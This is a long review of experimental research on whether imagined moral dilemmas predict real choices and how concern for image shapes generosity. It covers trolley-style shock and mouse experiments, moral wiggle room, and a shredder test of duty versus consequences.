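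These objections weaken the claim that moral principles are unstable more than they weaken the claim that a single dilemma poorly predicts a person's other choices. Even if people hold many separate rules, a researcher who wants to know whether someone will lie still has to ask about lying. Psychologists have often used trolley problems to sort people into utilitarians and deontologists. Among these students, at these stakes, that sorting predicted little beyond answers to other trolley-like questions.

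Bénabou and colleagues suggest, to explain their results, that participants had only vague ideas of what their preference should be, so minor cues could sway them. This is close to Lichtenstein and Slovic's view, but the experiment doesn't test it. To show that cues sway people, researchers have to change the cue while keeping the dilemma the same. They would also need to have people play the lying game more than once to show that they lack a settled view on lying, much as Boerstler and colleagues repeated their questions about kidney patients. When researchers have repeated moral questions, even hard ones, most people have given the same answer most of the time.

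A follow-up experiment may help to explain the inconsistency. Bénabou and colleagues registered it in November 2024, with a planned 480 participants, who could leave their decisions partly to chance. For example, instead of choosing to lie or tell the truth, a participant could ask for a 30% chance of sending one message and a 70% chance of sending the other. If people struggle to choose between results and principles, they should use this option more often in the original tasks than in the aligned versions or the generosity games. Even a clear result would not show that people lack a settled ranking, because someone who ranks the two options almost equally might also be glad to leave the decision to chance. Henkel told The Unjournal that a new version of the paper was in progress, but RePEc's *Luca Henkel*, a list of publications that runs into 2026, includes no version later than 2024.

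## Whether imagined choices predict real ones

Suppose 100 people say whether they would give up 100 euros to save a life, and all of them later face the same choice with real money. Seventy say they would donate, but only 50 do. People overstated their generosity on average, but their answers may still help predict who donates. If all 50 donors had said yes, the answers were useful, because everyone who said no kept the money. If 35 of the donors had said yes and 15 had said no, then half of those who said yes and half of those who said no donated, so the answers did not help predict who would donate.

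These two results are easy to confuse. Researchers can test whether imagined and real choices differ on average by comparing a group that imagines the choice with another that makes it, as most surveys of what people would pay do. To test whether a person's answer predicts what they do, researchers have to question and observe the same people, which few experiments do.

### Money against pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each participant in Cambridge a £20 note. In each of 20 rounds, another volunteer was due to receive a painful electric shock. The participant could spend up to £1 per round to weaken the shock, and spending the full pound cancelled it. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by up to ten, so someone who spent nothing might go home with £200. Participants met the volunteer, felt a mild sample shock and watched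 the volunteer's hand react on what they believed was live video. The volunteer was working with the researchers, and the video was a recording.

The 20 people who took part in the real version kept an average of £12.52. Another 26, who read a short description and imagined what they would do, chose to keep an average of £1.53. Of 88 others who guessed how the two versions would compare, 74% expected the opposite, that participants would be kinder when the shocks were real.

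Part of the gap may come from how the researchers worded the question. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money, so someone inclined to pay to stop half the shocks could not easily say so. The reported average and spread match what we would see if two people kept the full £20 and the other 24 kept nothing. In the real task, everyone kept at least some of the money.

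FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three fuller versions of the imagined task on new participants. The first gave a longer description, and the second had people work through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the third, "near-real" version, people also met the volunteer and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money with each fuller version, and the 15 in the near-real version kept about as much as those who had decided for real. The researchers' explanation is that a bare description gives people little to base a choice on except the rule against hurting others, while a detailed one lets them feel tempted by the money.

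That is a plausible reading, but the groups were small. If answers varied as much in the near-real version as in the real one, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of £3. Each person also did only one version, so the experiment cannot show whether people who imagined being generous would have been generous in the real one.

### Meals in an orphanage

In 2014, Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford published a trolley problem experiment in which participants had nothing to gain, though their decisions affected a real donation. Five children in a Ugandan orphanage were about to lose a meal, and a participant could click a switch so that one other child lost a meal instead. The researchers showed participants photos and short biographies of some of the children.

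Later papers disagree about whether people were more willing to click when the meals were real. *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, by Colman, Gold and Pulford, reports that 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants clicked the switch in the real task. In an imagined version, 91% and 73% predicted that they would. But *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes the same research as finding that more people acted in the real version.

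Both accounts can be right because they compare real choices with different imagined ones. Colman and colleagues compare real meals with imagined meals. The other paper compares real meals with the standard trolley problem, in which a train is about to kill workmen, so the victims differ as well as the realism, a difference acknowledged in the paper. In the fairer comparison, between real and imagined meals, people overstated their willingness to sacrifice one child's meal by 11 percentage points in Britain and 24 in China.

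The same team also looked at whether people's moral judgments matched their actions. In one version, participants could save the five meals only by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat, much like pushing a man in front of a trolley. Fewer people thought this was permissible than thought clicking the switch was, which is the usual pattern in imagined cases. But the share who dragged the photo did not differ significantly from the share who clicked the switch. Individuals' views on whether the act was right were still related to what they did.

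Real stakes can change the judgments too. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, staged a small game show in which pressing a button affected other people's winnings. More participants thought a player should press the button than thought an audience member should. When people only imagined the show, more thought an audience member should press it than thought a player should.

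### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared imagined and real choices both on average and for individuals. Students at Ghent University read ten imagined trolley-style dilemmas and rated, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and found two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. A separate group of 83 students rated the ten dilemmas and then read a description of the mouse experiment.

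Of those who imagined the mice, 66% said they would press the button. In the laboratory, 84% pressed it, so people chose the consequentialist option more often when the mice were real.

People's ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted what they said they would do to imaginary mice. With each extra point of approval for sacrifice, the odds of choosing to press rose by a factor of 2.14, which would raise a 66% chance of pressing to 81%. For real mice the factor was only 1.35, which would raise an 84% chance to 88%, and the effect was not statistically significant. Measures of empathy, psychopathy and enjoyment of hard thinking did not predict the real decision either.

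The ratings did predict how people experienced the decision. Students who had approved more strongly of sacrifice in the imagined dilemmas pressed the button sooner, doubted their choice less and felt less uncomfortable. Bostyn and colleagues therefore concluded that such dilemmas are useful for understanding moral thinking but have little value for predicting behaviour.

### The dispute over the mice

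Several groups of psychologists challenged that conclusion in the journal that published it. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the two links differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. They also calculated that the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

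Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected to how the researchers had used the ratings. The students had rated both the sacrifice and doing nothing, and Plunkett and Greene thought the gap between the two ratings was the natural predictor. With that measure, the odds of pressing when the mice were real rose by a factor of 1.56 per point, a result that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.077).

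In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the study could not settle whether the links differed. They rejected the gap between ratings as too crude a measure, because it is zero both for someone who finds the two options perfectly acceptable and for someone who finds them equally appalling. They stood by their main result, arguing that with 192 students they had a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one for imaginary mice.

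This last argument offers limited reassurance. The published figures for the real mice imply a 95% confidence interval for the factor of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which is compatible with no link at all but also with one as strong as the link for imaginary mice. Only about 31 students did not press the button, and it is hard to tell what distinguishes such a small group.

The comparison between real and imaginary mice is also uneven. Students in the imagined group answered the mouse question after ten similar dilemmas, apparently in the same sitting, so they may have tried to be consistent with their earlier answers. Students in the real group had a week or more to forget their ratings.

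Colman and colleagues raised a more basic problem. The ten dilemmas measured what people judged appropriate, while the mouse experiment recorded what people did, and nobody asked the students in the laboratory whether pressing the button was right. No student responded to both the imagined and the real version of the mouse experiment. The study therefore tested whether general moral ratings predict a particular act, not whether people can predict their own behaviour in a situation described to them.

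Colman and colleagues also objected to the deception. Experimental economists have long refused to deceive participants, partly because people who expect tricks stop believing what experimenters tell them. The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments with fake shocks are famous, and the critics wondered whether the Ghent students had believed that the shocks in their experiment were real.

Bostyn and Roets answered that actually shocking the mice after the timer ran out would not have changed what students believed while choosing. They had also asked about scepticism, and excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results. But the original paper reports that students were on average 55% sure that no shock would follow. They were asked during the debriefing that revealed the truth, so hindsight may have inflated the figure. Even so, many students probably thought the mice might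 be shocked but were not certain of it.

### Real shocks to people

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024) then tested 438 participants in an experiment with real shocks and human victims, reported in *Beyond Hypotheticals*. Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Participants first answered a set of imagined dilemmas, including the classic trolley problem and one about bombing a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. In one version, redirecting it meant walking up to the third person and pressing a button on their shoulder.

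This time, answers to the imagined dilemmas predicted what people did, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, the later version of the paper, adds a second study, bringing the total to 794 people. It concludes that the imagined answers "moderately predict" real behaviour.

Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again, with the same three people. In the original study, 35% switched. According to Bostyn, knowing someone's first decision did not help predict the second. This is consistent with 65% of people repeating their choice, because two unrelated choices would match that often if about 77% of people picked the more popular option each time.

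People's imagined answers helped a little in predicting their first real choice, but that choice did not help predict their second. This should trouble economists who regard real behaviour as the best evidence of a person's values. However, the switching was not random, as people who switched mostly wanted to share out the pain. Someone who spares the pair in the first round and the single person in the second may be following the same principle of fairness both times. Researchers cannot detect that principle with a one-off dilemma, because nobody in it has suffered yet.

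Other participants gave reasons that fit neither consequentialism nor a duty not to harm. Some thought the pair should take the shocks because pain was easier to bear in company. Others wanted to leave the matter to fate and avoid responsibility. A researcher who scored only the choices would have counted these people as deontologists. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of a leading theory of moral judgment, objects to this habit of labelling every "do nothing" response deontological.

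Plunkett and Greene had defended trolley problems by arguing that they were meant to reveal contrasts between cases, such as people's greater reluctance to push a man than to pull a switch, rather than to test personality. But in the shock experiment, people were about as willing to redirect the shock up close as from a distance, and the orphanage experiment had found no significant difference between dragging a photo and clicking a switch. Neither result rules out a small difference, and pressing a button on someone's shoulder is very different from pushing them to their death. Still, the best-known contrast in people's judgments has not yet appeared clearly in their behaviour.

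### Why one study found a link and the other did not

The two experiments probably don't conflict, because the mouse study could easily have missed a modest link that shows up among several hundred people. If the true correlation between imagined answers and real choices is 0.1, a study of 192 people would find a statistically significant link only about 28% of the time. The chance rises to about 55% with 438 people and about 80% with 794.

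The later experiment also resembled the imagined dilemmas more closely, because both involved people. Someone's views on sacrificing a stranger may have little to do with how they treat mice. The later experiment also used real shocks, so disbelief should have been less of a problem. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed to the different results, but sample size alone could explain them.

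Other evidence also suggests a weak link. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, recruited 301 people who had answered imagined trolley problems four to five years earlier. In the new study, the trolley threatened other participants' one-dollar bonuses, and some decisions had real consequences, though the decision-maker's own bonus was not at risk. People who had always minimised deaths in the earlier study were about 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses in every scenario.

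The difference is impressive after so long, but some of it may reflect attention more than morality. Several scenarios had bonuses on only one track, and people who let the trolley destroy them may just not have been paying attention. When Dickinson counted only the scenarios with money on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was not significant on the usual two-sided test. Dickinson also describes the results of research with mice as mixed, and lists a 2025 replication by Bostyn's group among the criticisms of that research.

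Imagined choices seem to predict generosity better than they predict sacrifice. Evans and Brandt cite an analysis of 82 studies in which the way people imagined dividing money between themselves and others reliably predicted how cooperative they were, whether or not the stakes were real. This fits the earlier evidence that people's generosity is more consistent than their choices between principles and results. Imagined choices can't predict real ones well if a person's real choices vary from one situation to another.

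### Which way the average moves

The table compares imagined and real choices, including two earlier comparisons that used tuberculosis donations.

| Choice | Own money at stake? | Imagined | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money kept instead of preventing shocks (FeldmanHall and colleagues) | Yes | £1.53 of £20 | £12.52 of £20 |
| Give up 100 euros to save a life (Bénabou and colleagues) | Yes | 71% | 48% |
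| Take one child's meal to save five, British participants (Colman and colleagues) | No | 91% | 80% |
| The same, Chinese participants | No | 73% | 49% |
| Shock one mouse to spare five (Bostyn and colleagues) | No | 66% | 84% |
| Redirect a donation to save three lives instead of one (Bénabou and colleagues) | No | 79% | 76% |

When people could gain money, they were more selfish in real choices than in imagined ones. When they had no money to gain, the effect of real stakes varied. Real stakes made people more willing to sacrifice one for several in the mouse experiment, but less willing in the orphanage experiment, and had no significant effect on choices about donated lives.

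According to Medical Xpress (2018), Bostyn has suggested that people imagining a choice can pick the most socially acceptable answer because they won't have to live with the result. This would explain why people imagine giving up money that they would really keep. It could also explain the mice, if refusing to harm an innocent animal looks better than harming it to spare others. But it doesn't explain why people were more willing to say they would take a child's meal than to take it, since a desire to look good should have made them reluctant to say so.

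Colman and colleagues prefer to explain this by a "hot-cold empathy gap", in which calm people misjudge how they will act once their emotions are engaged. This is probably true, but it doesn't specify which emotion will determine the choice. A leading theory of moral judgment links emotion to refusing to sacrifice one for many, so people should have refused more often with live mice than with imaginary ones, but they refused less often. Bostyn and colleagues note that people also make more consequentialist choices in virtual-reality versions of the trolley problem.

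The best explanation is that imagined choices leave things out, and the direction of the shift depends on what is missing. When the temptation of real money is missing, people turn out more selfish than they expected. The two tuberculosis choices are good evidence for this, because answers shifted only in the one that offered people money. The near-real version of the shock experiment fits this explanation less well, because people kept as much imaginary money as real money. Perhaps imagining a choice vividly enough lets people feel the temptation in advance, but only 15 people took part in that version.

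When no money is on offer, the explanation is more speculative. Students in the mouse laboratory could see five animals in one cage and one in the other while a timer ran down, which may have made it harder to do nothing. The orphans were on another continent, and Bostyn and Roets point out that the children would gain meals overall whatever a participant chose. They suggest that inflicting pain may differ from taking away a benefit. That could explain why real choices differed from imagined ones in opposite directions in the two experiments, but the experiments also differed in their victims, their participants and the time that passed before anyone suffered. To tell which difference mattered, researchers would have to give people the same dilemma in the same room, with real and imaginary stakes, and change one feature at a time.

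## How much moral choice is done for image

Bénabou and colleagues used the saving-a-life choice to test whether people give differently when others are watching, and whether any difference depends on the method. They split 697 people into four groups. Two groups got the single offer of 100 euros, and two filled in the price list. For each method, one group chose in private and the other knew that a committee would see their choices.

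To keep the private choices anonymous, the experimenter began each session by drawing a cubicle number from a bag. The participant in that cubicle made no decisions and handed out sealed envelopes in the next room at the end. The researchers who filled the envelopes never saw who collected them, and the participant who handed them out didn't know what was inside.

In the watched groups, participants saw the committee's room before they chose. They knew that the researchers would project their choice onto a wall, next to a randomly assigned partner's, and that they would have to read both aloud while three students rated them. Partners in the private groups also saw each other's choices, but on screen and anonymously. The researchers wanted some image concern in every group because their model predicts a difference between the methods only if people care at least a little about how they look.

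The table shows the share who chose to save a life when the alternative was 100 euros.

| | In private | Watched | Effect of the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single offer | 58.8% | 62.5% | 3.7 points |
| Price list | 48.3% | 71.9% | 23.6 points |

The pattern matches the model's prediction. The single offer produced more donations in private, by 10.5 points, and the list produced more when people were watched, by 9.4 points. But neither gap quite reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065 and 0.070). If the two methods really gave the same result, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

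The evidence is stronger that the committee affected the two methods differently. It raised giving by about 20 points more on the list than in the single offer (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 34 points), a difference significant at the 1% level.

The experiment shows that being watched matters a great deal on this price list, and more than it does for a single offer. It does not firmly establish that the ranking of the two methods reverses, because the 20-point difference could also have arisen if the methods agreed in private and differed only in front of the committee. Bénabou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

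### What the committee changed

On the list, about a third of the people who saved a life in front of the committee would apparently have taken the cash in private. With the single offer, about 6% would have, although the experiment was too small to rule out a committee effect more than three times as large. Neither figure counts people who saved a life to impress themselves, since they could do that in private too.

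The watched group's answers on the list also resemble the imagined choices, in which 71% said they would save the life.

Knowing that a committee of three students would rate their choice may have reminded people that it was a moral one and made them think harder about the patients, as well as making them worry about their image. Bénabou and colleagues describe the treatment as changing both the visibility and the moral salience of the choice. But a reminder alone doesn't easily explain why the committee had so little effect on the single offer.

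They also considered whether the list format might distort answers. People may drift towards the middle of a list, misunderstand it, or answer differently because of its extra random draw. To limit the drift, the researchers had set the single offer at 100 euros, the list's midpoint. Any of these distortions could raise or lower answers on the list, but it is hard to see why a committee's presence would reverse the direction.

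As a further check, they offered 366 other people a 35-euro voucher for the university's online shop, which sells items such as sweatshirts. Wanting such a voucher is unlikely to affect many people's reputations. In a single offer, 25.3% preferred the voucher to 10 euros, and on a list of amounts from 0 to 20 euros, 29.8% did. The difference was not significant (p = 0.35), and it ran in the opposite direction to the private gap for donations. This is good evidence that the list does not simply discourage people from turning down money. But nobody watched these participants, so the check can't show whether being watched by a committee would have changed their choices about vouchers.

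Being watched by the committee also led more people to turn down every amount on the list. In private, 26.4% (47 of 178) still chose the donation over 200 euros, compared with 43.8% (78 of 178) when watched.

### Moral wiggle room

A committee adds pressure to look good. Other researchers have reduced that pressure by giving people an excuse to be selfish. If people give because they care about the recipient, the excuse should make no difference.

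The best-known experiment of this type is by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007), and Bénabou and Henkel describe it in their review. A dictator chooses between option A, which pays the dictator $6, and option B, which pays $5. The recipient's payoff depends on which of two equally likely versions of the game they are playing.

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
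| A: dictator gets $6 | recipient gets $1 | recipient gets $5 |
| B: dictator gets $5 | recipient gets $5 | recipient gets $1 |

When dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, 74% took $5 instead of $6. Other dictators did not know whether their interests conflicted, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 56% clicked, and most of the rest took the $6.

Someone who would give up a dollar so that a stranger gets four more has good reason to click and find out how the choice affects the stranger. A selfish person who doesn't care about looking good has no reason to click or to avoid clicking. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. Being able to avoid finding out gives such people what the researchers called moral wiggle room, because they can take the larger amount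 and tell themselves that it may have done no harm.

The original experiment was small, with 32 dictators who could click to learn how their choice affected the other player and 19 in the comparison group, but the result has held up. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled data from 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided this kind of information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone had it.

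The share of people who stay ignorant varies a lot, however. It ranged from 16% to 73% across the 14 studies using the original game that Grossman and Hua (2025) looked at in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*. They also list studies that found no use of wiggle room, including some with Norwegian participants, and note that small changes in wording can have large effects.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure that hid the choice from the experimenter, and confirmed the original finding. According to Bénabou and Henkel, 53% of their participants avoided the information. If image is the cause, it must be largely people's image of themselves.

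### How much of the avoidance is about image?

People can also fail to click a button because they are lazy, confused or not paying attention. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran six studies with 6,421 people to separate these causes from concern for image. In their main comparison, they kept the game the same but sent the dictator's payment to another participant. Dictators who gain nothing from either option have no selfishness to hide, and they can click the button and do the decent thing without losing money. Any avoidance that remains must therefore have a cause other than image.

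When their own money was at stake, between 62% and 73% of people avoided the information, depending on the study. Most of this avoidance remained when only other people's money was at stake, with between 41% and 56% still avoiding the information. Exley and Kessler attribute the difference to image, which makes image responsible for between 14% and 34% of the avoidance, or about 23% when the six studies are pooled.

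Researchers had often estimated the role of image by comparing how many people avoid the information with how many act selfishly when they know the facts. In Exley and Kessler's data, that method would have attributed 40% to 56% of the avoidance to image. The method wrongly assumes that all generous people who don't click are protecting their image, when some of them did not notice what the button was for.

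A weakness of the new control is that people may pay less attention when they have no money at stake. Exley and Kessler tested this by having dictators receive both payments themselves. The information was then worth more to them than in the original game and had no moral significance, yet 55% still avoided it. In the same study, 56% avoided it when strangers received both payments, so a lack of personal interest does not seem to explain the result.

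Changing the screen had a much larger effect than removing image concerns. When Exley and Kessler made people say whether they wanted the information before choosing an option, the share who avoided it fell from 65% to 21%. Bénabou and Henkel interpret the same result in an earlier experiment as a sign of self-image concerns, because it is harder to feel altruistic after actively refusing to find out. But Exley and Kessler also saw avoidance fall from 45% to 20% when only strangers' money was at stake and people had no selfishness to excuse. Inattention can therefore produce the same pattern.

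Bénabou and Henkel describe an opera house that asked customers booking tickets online to donate to disadvantaged schoolchildren. Donations were lower when customers could skip the question than when they had to tick a box such as "No, thank you". Bénabou and Henkel suggest that ticking the box may have made people feel mean, but it may also have made them notice the request.

Some people pay to avoid learning whether they could help a charity, so inattention is a poor explanation for their ignorance. In an experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech, participants could open an envelope that held either a $10 donation or nothing. They then chose between giving its contents to charity and taking about $2.50 for themselves. Bénabou and Henkel report that slightly under half left the envelope closed, and that about 30% still did when leaving it closed cost them ten cents. A selfish person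 with no image to protect would have opened the envelope to save the ten cents, then taken the $2.50 whatever it held.

Some people will also pay to escape the choice. In another experiment that Bénabou and Henkel describe, dictators decided how to divide $10 and then learned that they could take $9 instead, and the recipient would never hear about the game. About 28% took the $9. The desire to avoid looking selfish explains their choice better than greed or kindness, since these dictators could have had $10 by keeping everything or helped the recipient by sharing. But they may have cared as much about the recipient's opinion of them as about their own.

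### Risk as an excuse

People give less when their donation is more likely to achieve nothing. This could be because many people dislike risk. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2015) tested whether people also use the risk as an excuse to give less, by comparing how they treat the same risk when they have something to gain and when they do not.

Suppose a lottery ticket gives a charity a 50% chance of receiving 10 euros. A cautious person choosing between this ticket and a certain donation might value the ticket the same as a certain 4 euros for the charity. If caution is the only thing involved, the person should value the ticket the same way when the alternative is money for themselves. If they now treat it as worth only a certain 2 euros for the charity, they are using the risk as a reason to keep the money.

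Exley found this kind of shift in a laboratory experiment. When participants had to trade money for themselves against money for a charity, they became more averse to risks affecting the charity and less averse to risks affecting themselves. Both changes made it easier to choose their own payoff. A later replication found a smaller version of the first change but did not find the second. It is therefore safer to conclude that people exaggerate the risk that a donation will be wasted than that they change their attitude to every risk.

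Exley's comparison addresses one of the main problems in the wiggle-room experiments, which is that confusion about lotteries or dislike of uncertainty could explain people's choices. Either should be just as strong when only the charity's money is involved. It is less clear that the shift is about image. People may play down a charity's chances to feel better about keeping the money, but wanting the money could also distort their judgment directly.

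### When an audience makes little difference

If people do what sounds right in order to look good, moral language should influence them more when others are watching. Capraro, Jordan and Tappin tested this prediction with 3,610 people online in *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?* (2020). Valerio Capraro is the psychologist who later reviewed the six tasks about principles for The Unjournal.

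Participants chose how to pay three people, including themselves. In the first of two studies, one option gave everyone 13 cents. The other gave 23 cents to one of the other two people and 13 cents to everyone else, so the participant earned the same either way. Some participants saw neutral labels, while others saw the equal split described as "fair".

Everyone then played a trust game as the player who receives the money. Half of them knew that their partner would first see how they had chosen, which gave that half a financial reason to look trustworthy, on top of any wish to be liked.

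Calling the equal split "fair" made people more likely to choose it, whether or not their partner would see the choice. We calculate from the published estimates that the label raised the share choosing it from about 45% to 59% in private, and from about 42% to 61% in public. The effect in private (14 points) was about three-quarters of the effect in public (19 points), and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.145).

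This is evidence against the idea that people respond to moral words mainly to impress others, but it does not rule out a modest role for reputation. Even with both studies combined, Capraro and colleagues had less than an 80% chance of detecting an increase smaller than nine points. The audience did significantly strengthen the effect among people in the larger study who answered every comprehension question correctly (p = 0.029), but this exploratory subgroup analysis deserves less weight than the main result.

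The experiment also does not rule out that image matters in private. People might choose the "fair" option to feel fair. Capraro and colleagues suggest that people may be so used to being watched that they protect their reputations out of habit, even when they know nobody can see them.

The results conflict less with those from Bonn than they appear to. Capraro and colleagues gave people a single choice, and in Bonn the committee barely affected single choices either, though it had a large effect on the price list. The audiences also differed. Reading a decision aloud to three people in a room is probably more embarrassing than letting an anonymous stranger see it online. Testing moral wording on a price list in front of a committee would show whether the method or the audience matters more, but nobody has done this yet.

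### Limiting the effect of image

Researchers who want to know what people value apart from image can start by paying them privately. The Bonn procedure with sealed envelopes prevents experimenters from linking a payment to a participant, and it sacrifices only one participant's decisions per session. Privacy is especially important when people choose between 100 euros and a donation, because anyone who sees the payment knows what the person chose. But the double-blind experiments on wiggle room show that privacy does not stop people from avoiding facts that might make them feel selfish.

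*Measuring Image Concerns*, by Henry and Sonntag, takes another approach, using a game to measure how much each person cares about image. About a third of participants seemed not to care at all how others saw them, and another third cared strongly. This variation is hard to reconcile with the Bonn model, which assumes that everyone cares equally.

A researcher could give more weight to the moral choices of people who don't care about their image, but those people may differ in other ways. Henry and Sonntag found that participants who were more concerned about image tended to be less cooperative. Excluding image-conscious people from a study of generosity could therefore make the sample look more generous than the population.

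*Wigglers and the Willing*, a preprint, proposes a measure that also covers self-image. Each person divides money between themselves and someone else, then between two other people, and then repeats the first kind of choice with plausible deniability. Researchers can compare the points at which the person switches to the more selfish option. Someone who becomes much more selfish once they have an excuse was probably giving partly for appearances. The choice between two other people shows what they consider a good division when they have nothing to gain.

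Researchers can also test the same choice with two methods, giving some participants a single offer and others a price list. If the answers differ for a donation but not for something like a shop voucher, image is a likely reason. In the private Bonn groups, 48% of participants were willing to give up 100 euros under one method and 59% under the other. Reporting only one of those results would have hidden the difference.

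Such comparisons would need about 350 participants per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the private one in Bonn. Bénabou and colleagues had roughly half that many.

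## Whether refusing every price shows a principle

About a quarter of the students who filled in the Bonn price list in private turned down every amount, up to 200 euros, to save a life. They may have been following an absolute duty or protecting their image, or they might have accepted more than 200 euros, and their answers alone cannot show which.

Asking people why they refused doesn't help much, since someone protecting their image would also cite a principle. Some economists have therefore looked for situations in which people with different motives would behave differently.

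### Varying the chance that a choice counts

*Social preferences or sacred values* (Chen and Schonger, 2022) starts from Kant's example of a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. Kant thought you must not lie, even to save your friend. Such a duty applies to the act itself, so it should be just as binding when the act will probably have no effect.

In their test, a participant receives 20 Swiss francs, writes down how much of it to give to a charity, and seals the answer in an envelope. With a probability the participant knows in advance, the researchers open the envelope and carry out the decision. Otherwise they shred the envelope unopened, and the charity gets a fixed amount regardless of what the participant wrote.

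A pure consequentialist should write the same number whatever the probability. Suppose someone who cares only about results would rather give 5 francs than 8. Both answers lead to the same result if the researchers shred the envelope, and 5 leads to the better one if they open it, so this person should write 5 whether the chance of opening is 90% or 1%. Conversely, a consequentialist who chooses 5 over 8 at one probability must like the result of writing 5 at least as much, and should choose it at every other probability too.

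The proof in *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values* (2022) assumes that people respect stochastic dominance, meaning they never turn down a gamble that gives them at least as good a chance of reaching every level of satisfaction as the alternative. This allows for people who dislike risk or misjudge probabilities, but not for people who value a fair lottery for its own sake and would rather toss a coin between two outcomes than have a better chance of the one they prefer.

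Someone who puts duty first should not change their answer either. If they believe they must give at least half, they rule out every smaller gift, no matter how likely the researchers are to shred the envelope. They then choose among the remaining gifts by their results, so the argument about consequentialists applies to that choice.

Only a person who trades duty off against results has a reason to change. Suppose such a person would like to keep the money but feels uneasy about giving less than 10 francs, and that giving *d* francs causes unease worth (10 − *d*)²/16 francs. The unease comes from writing down a small number, so they feel it even if the researchers shred the envelope. If *p* is the probability that the choice counts, the person wants to minimise

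*pd* + (10 − *d*)²/16,

and the best gift is 10 − 8*p* francs.

| Chance that the choice counts | Cares only about results | Puts a duty to give half first | Trades duty off against results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 francs | 10 francs | 2 francs |
| 50% | 5 francs | 10 francs | 6 francs |
| 25% | 5 francs | 10 francs | 8 francs |

As the chance that the gift will actually be made falls, the expected cost of generosity falls too, but offering it satisfies the conscience just as much, so the person offers more. They would offer less if their duty were to give less than they otherwise would.

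The test can therefore show that some people in a group have mixed motives. It cannot identify anyone with an absolute principle, because a strict follower of duty and a pure consequentialist both give the same answer every time.

### Envelopes and a shredder

Chen and Schonger ran the experiment in Zurich with 264 people aged 18 to 30, who could give money to Doctors Without Borders. Participants watched a demonstration of the shredder and saw inside its bin. Each decision had either a 15 in 16 or a 3 in 16 chance of counting, and a spin of a wheel determined whether it did. The researchers opened 71 envelopes and destroyed the others, so the results are based on those 71 decisions. People gave 25% of their money on average when the decision would probably count and 38% when it probably would not. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, although a comparison of medians gave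 a clearer result (p = 0.04).

In a second experiment, 902 online workers divided 50 cents between themselves and the Red Cross, with a chance of between 1% and 100% that their decision would count. The average gift rose from 18% of the money when the decision was certain to count to 27% when the chance was 1%, a difference of about 4 or 5 cents. The overall trend was significant at the 5% level, and the large sample makes this the stronger evidence that the chance of a decision counting matters.

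Chen and Schonger found in Zurich that gifts rose as the decision became less likely to count, both when the charity otherwise got nothing (from 28% to 40%) and when it otherwise got all 20 francs (from 20% to 34%). A target for what the charity should receive on average would not explain both increases. If the choice had a 50% chance of counting, someone who wanted the charity to get 5 francs would have to write 10 in the first case and zero in the second. Participants also spent about as long on unlikely decisions as on likely ones, so laziness is not a good explanation either.

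These results are reasonable evidence that many people are not pure consequentialists about giving. They don't show that anyone has a principle they would never give up for money. If anything, people who give more when giving is cheaper are weighing their principles against the cost.

### Duty or self-image?

Bénabou and colleagues' image model makes the same prediction, because people expect to give up less money for a good reputation when they are less likely to have to pay. If the unease in the example is discomfort at looking stingy to oneself, every number in the last column of the table stays the same.

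The shredder solves part of this problem. In Zurich, neither the charity nor the experimenters could learn what was in a shredded envelope, so participants couldn't use its contents to impress them. But participants knew what they had written, and may have wanted to preserve their self-image. Chen and Schonger reply that self-image differs from Kantian duty because economists usually model self-image as an investment with later benefits or as something that depends on comparison with other people. This distinguishes the two concepts, but we still can't tell from these data which one motivated participants.

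The online experiment is more open to the objection, because the researchers could see every decision. Chen and Schonger thought that a wish to please the experimenter might make people's gifts vary less with the probability. Under the image model, that wish would make gifts vary more, because impressing the experimenter costs almost nothing when the decision has a 1% chance of counting.

Chen and Schonger also cite research on bone marrow registries, which found that members of ethnic groups more likely to be asked to donate are less likely to sign up. This could mean that people feel a duty to register but weigh it against the chance of painful surgery. But registering also makes people look good immediately, and the groups may differ in other ways.

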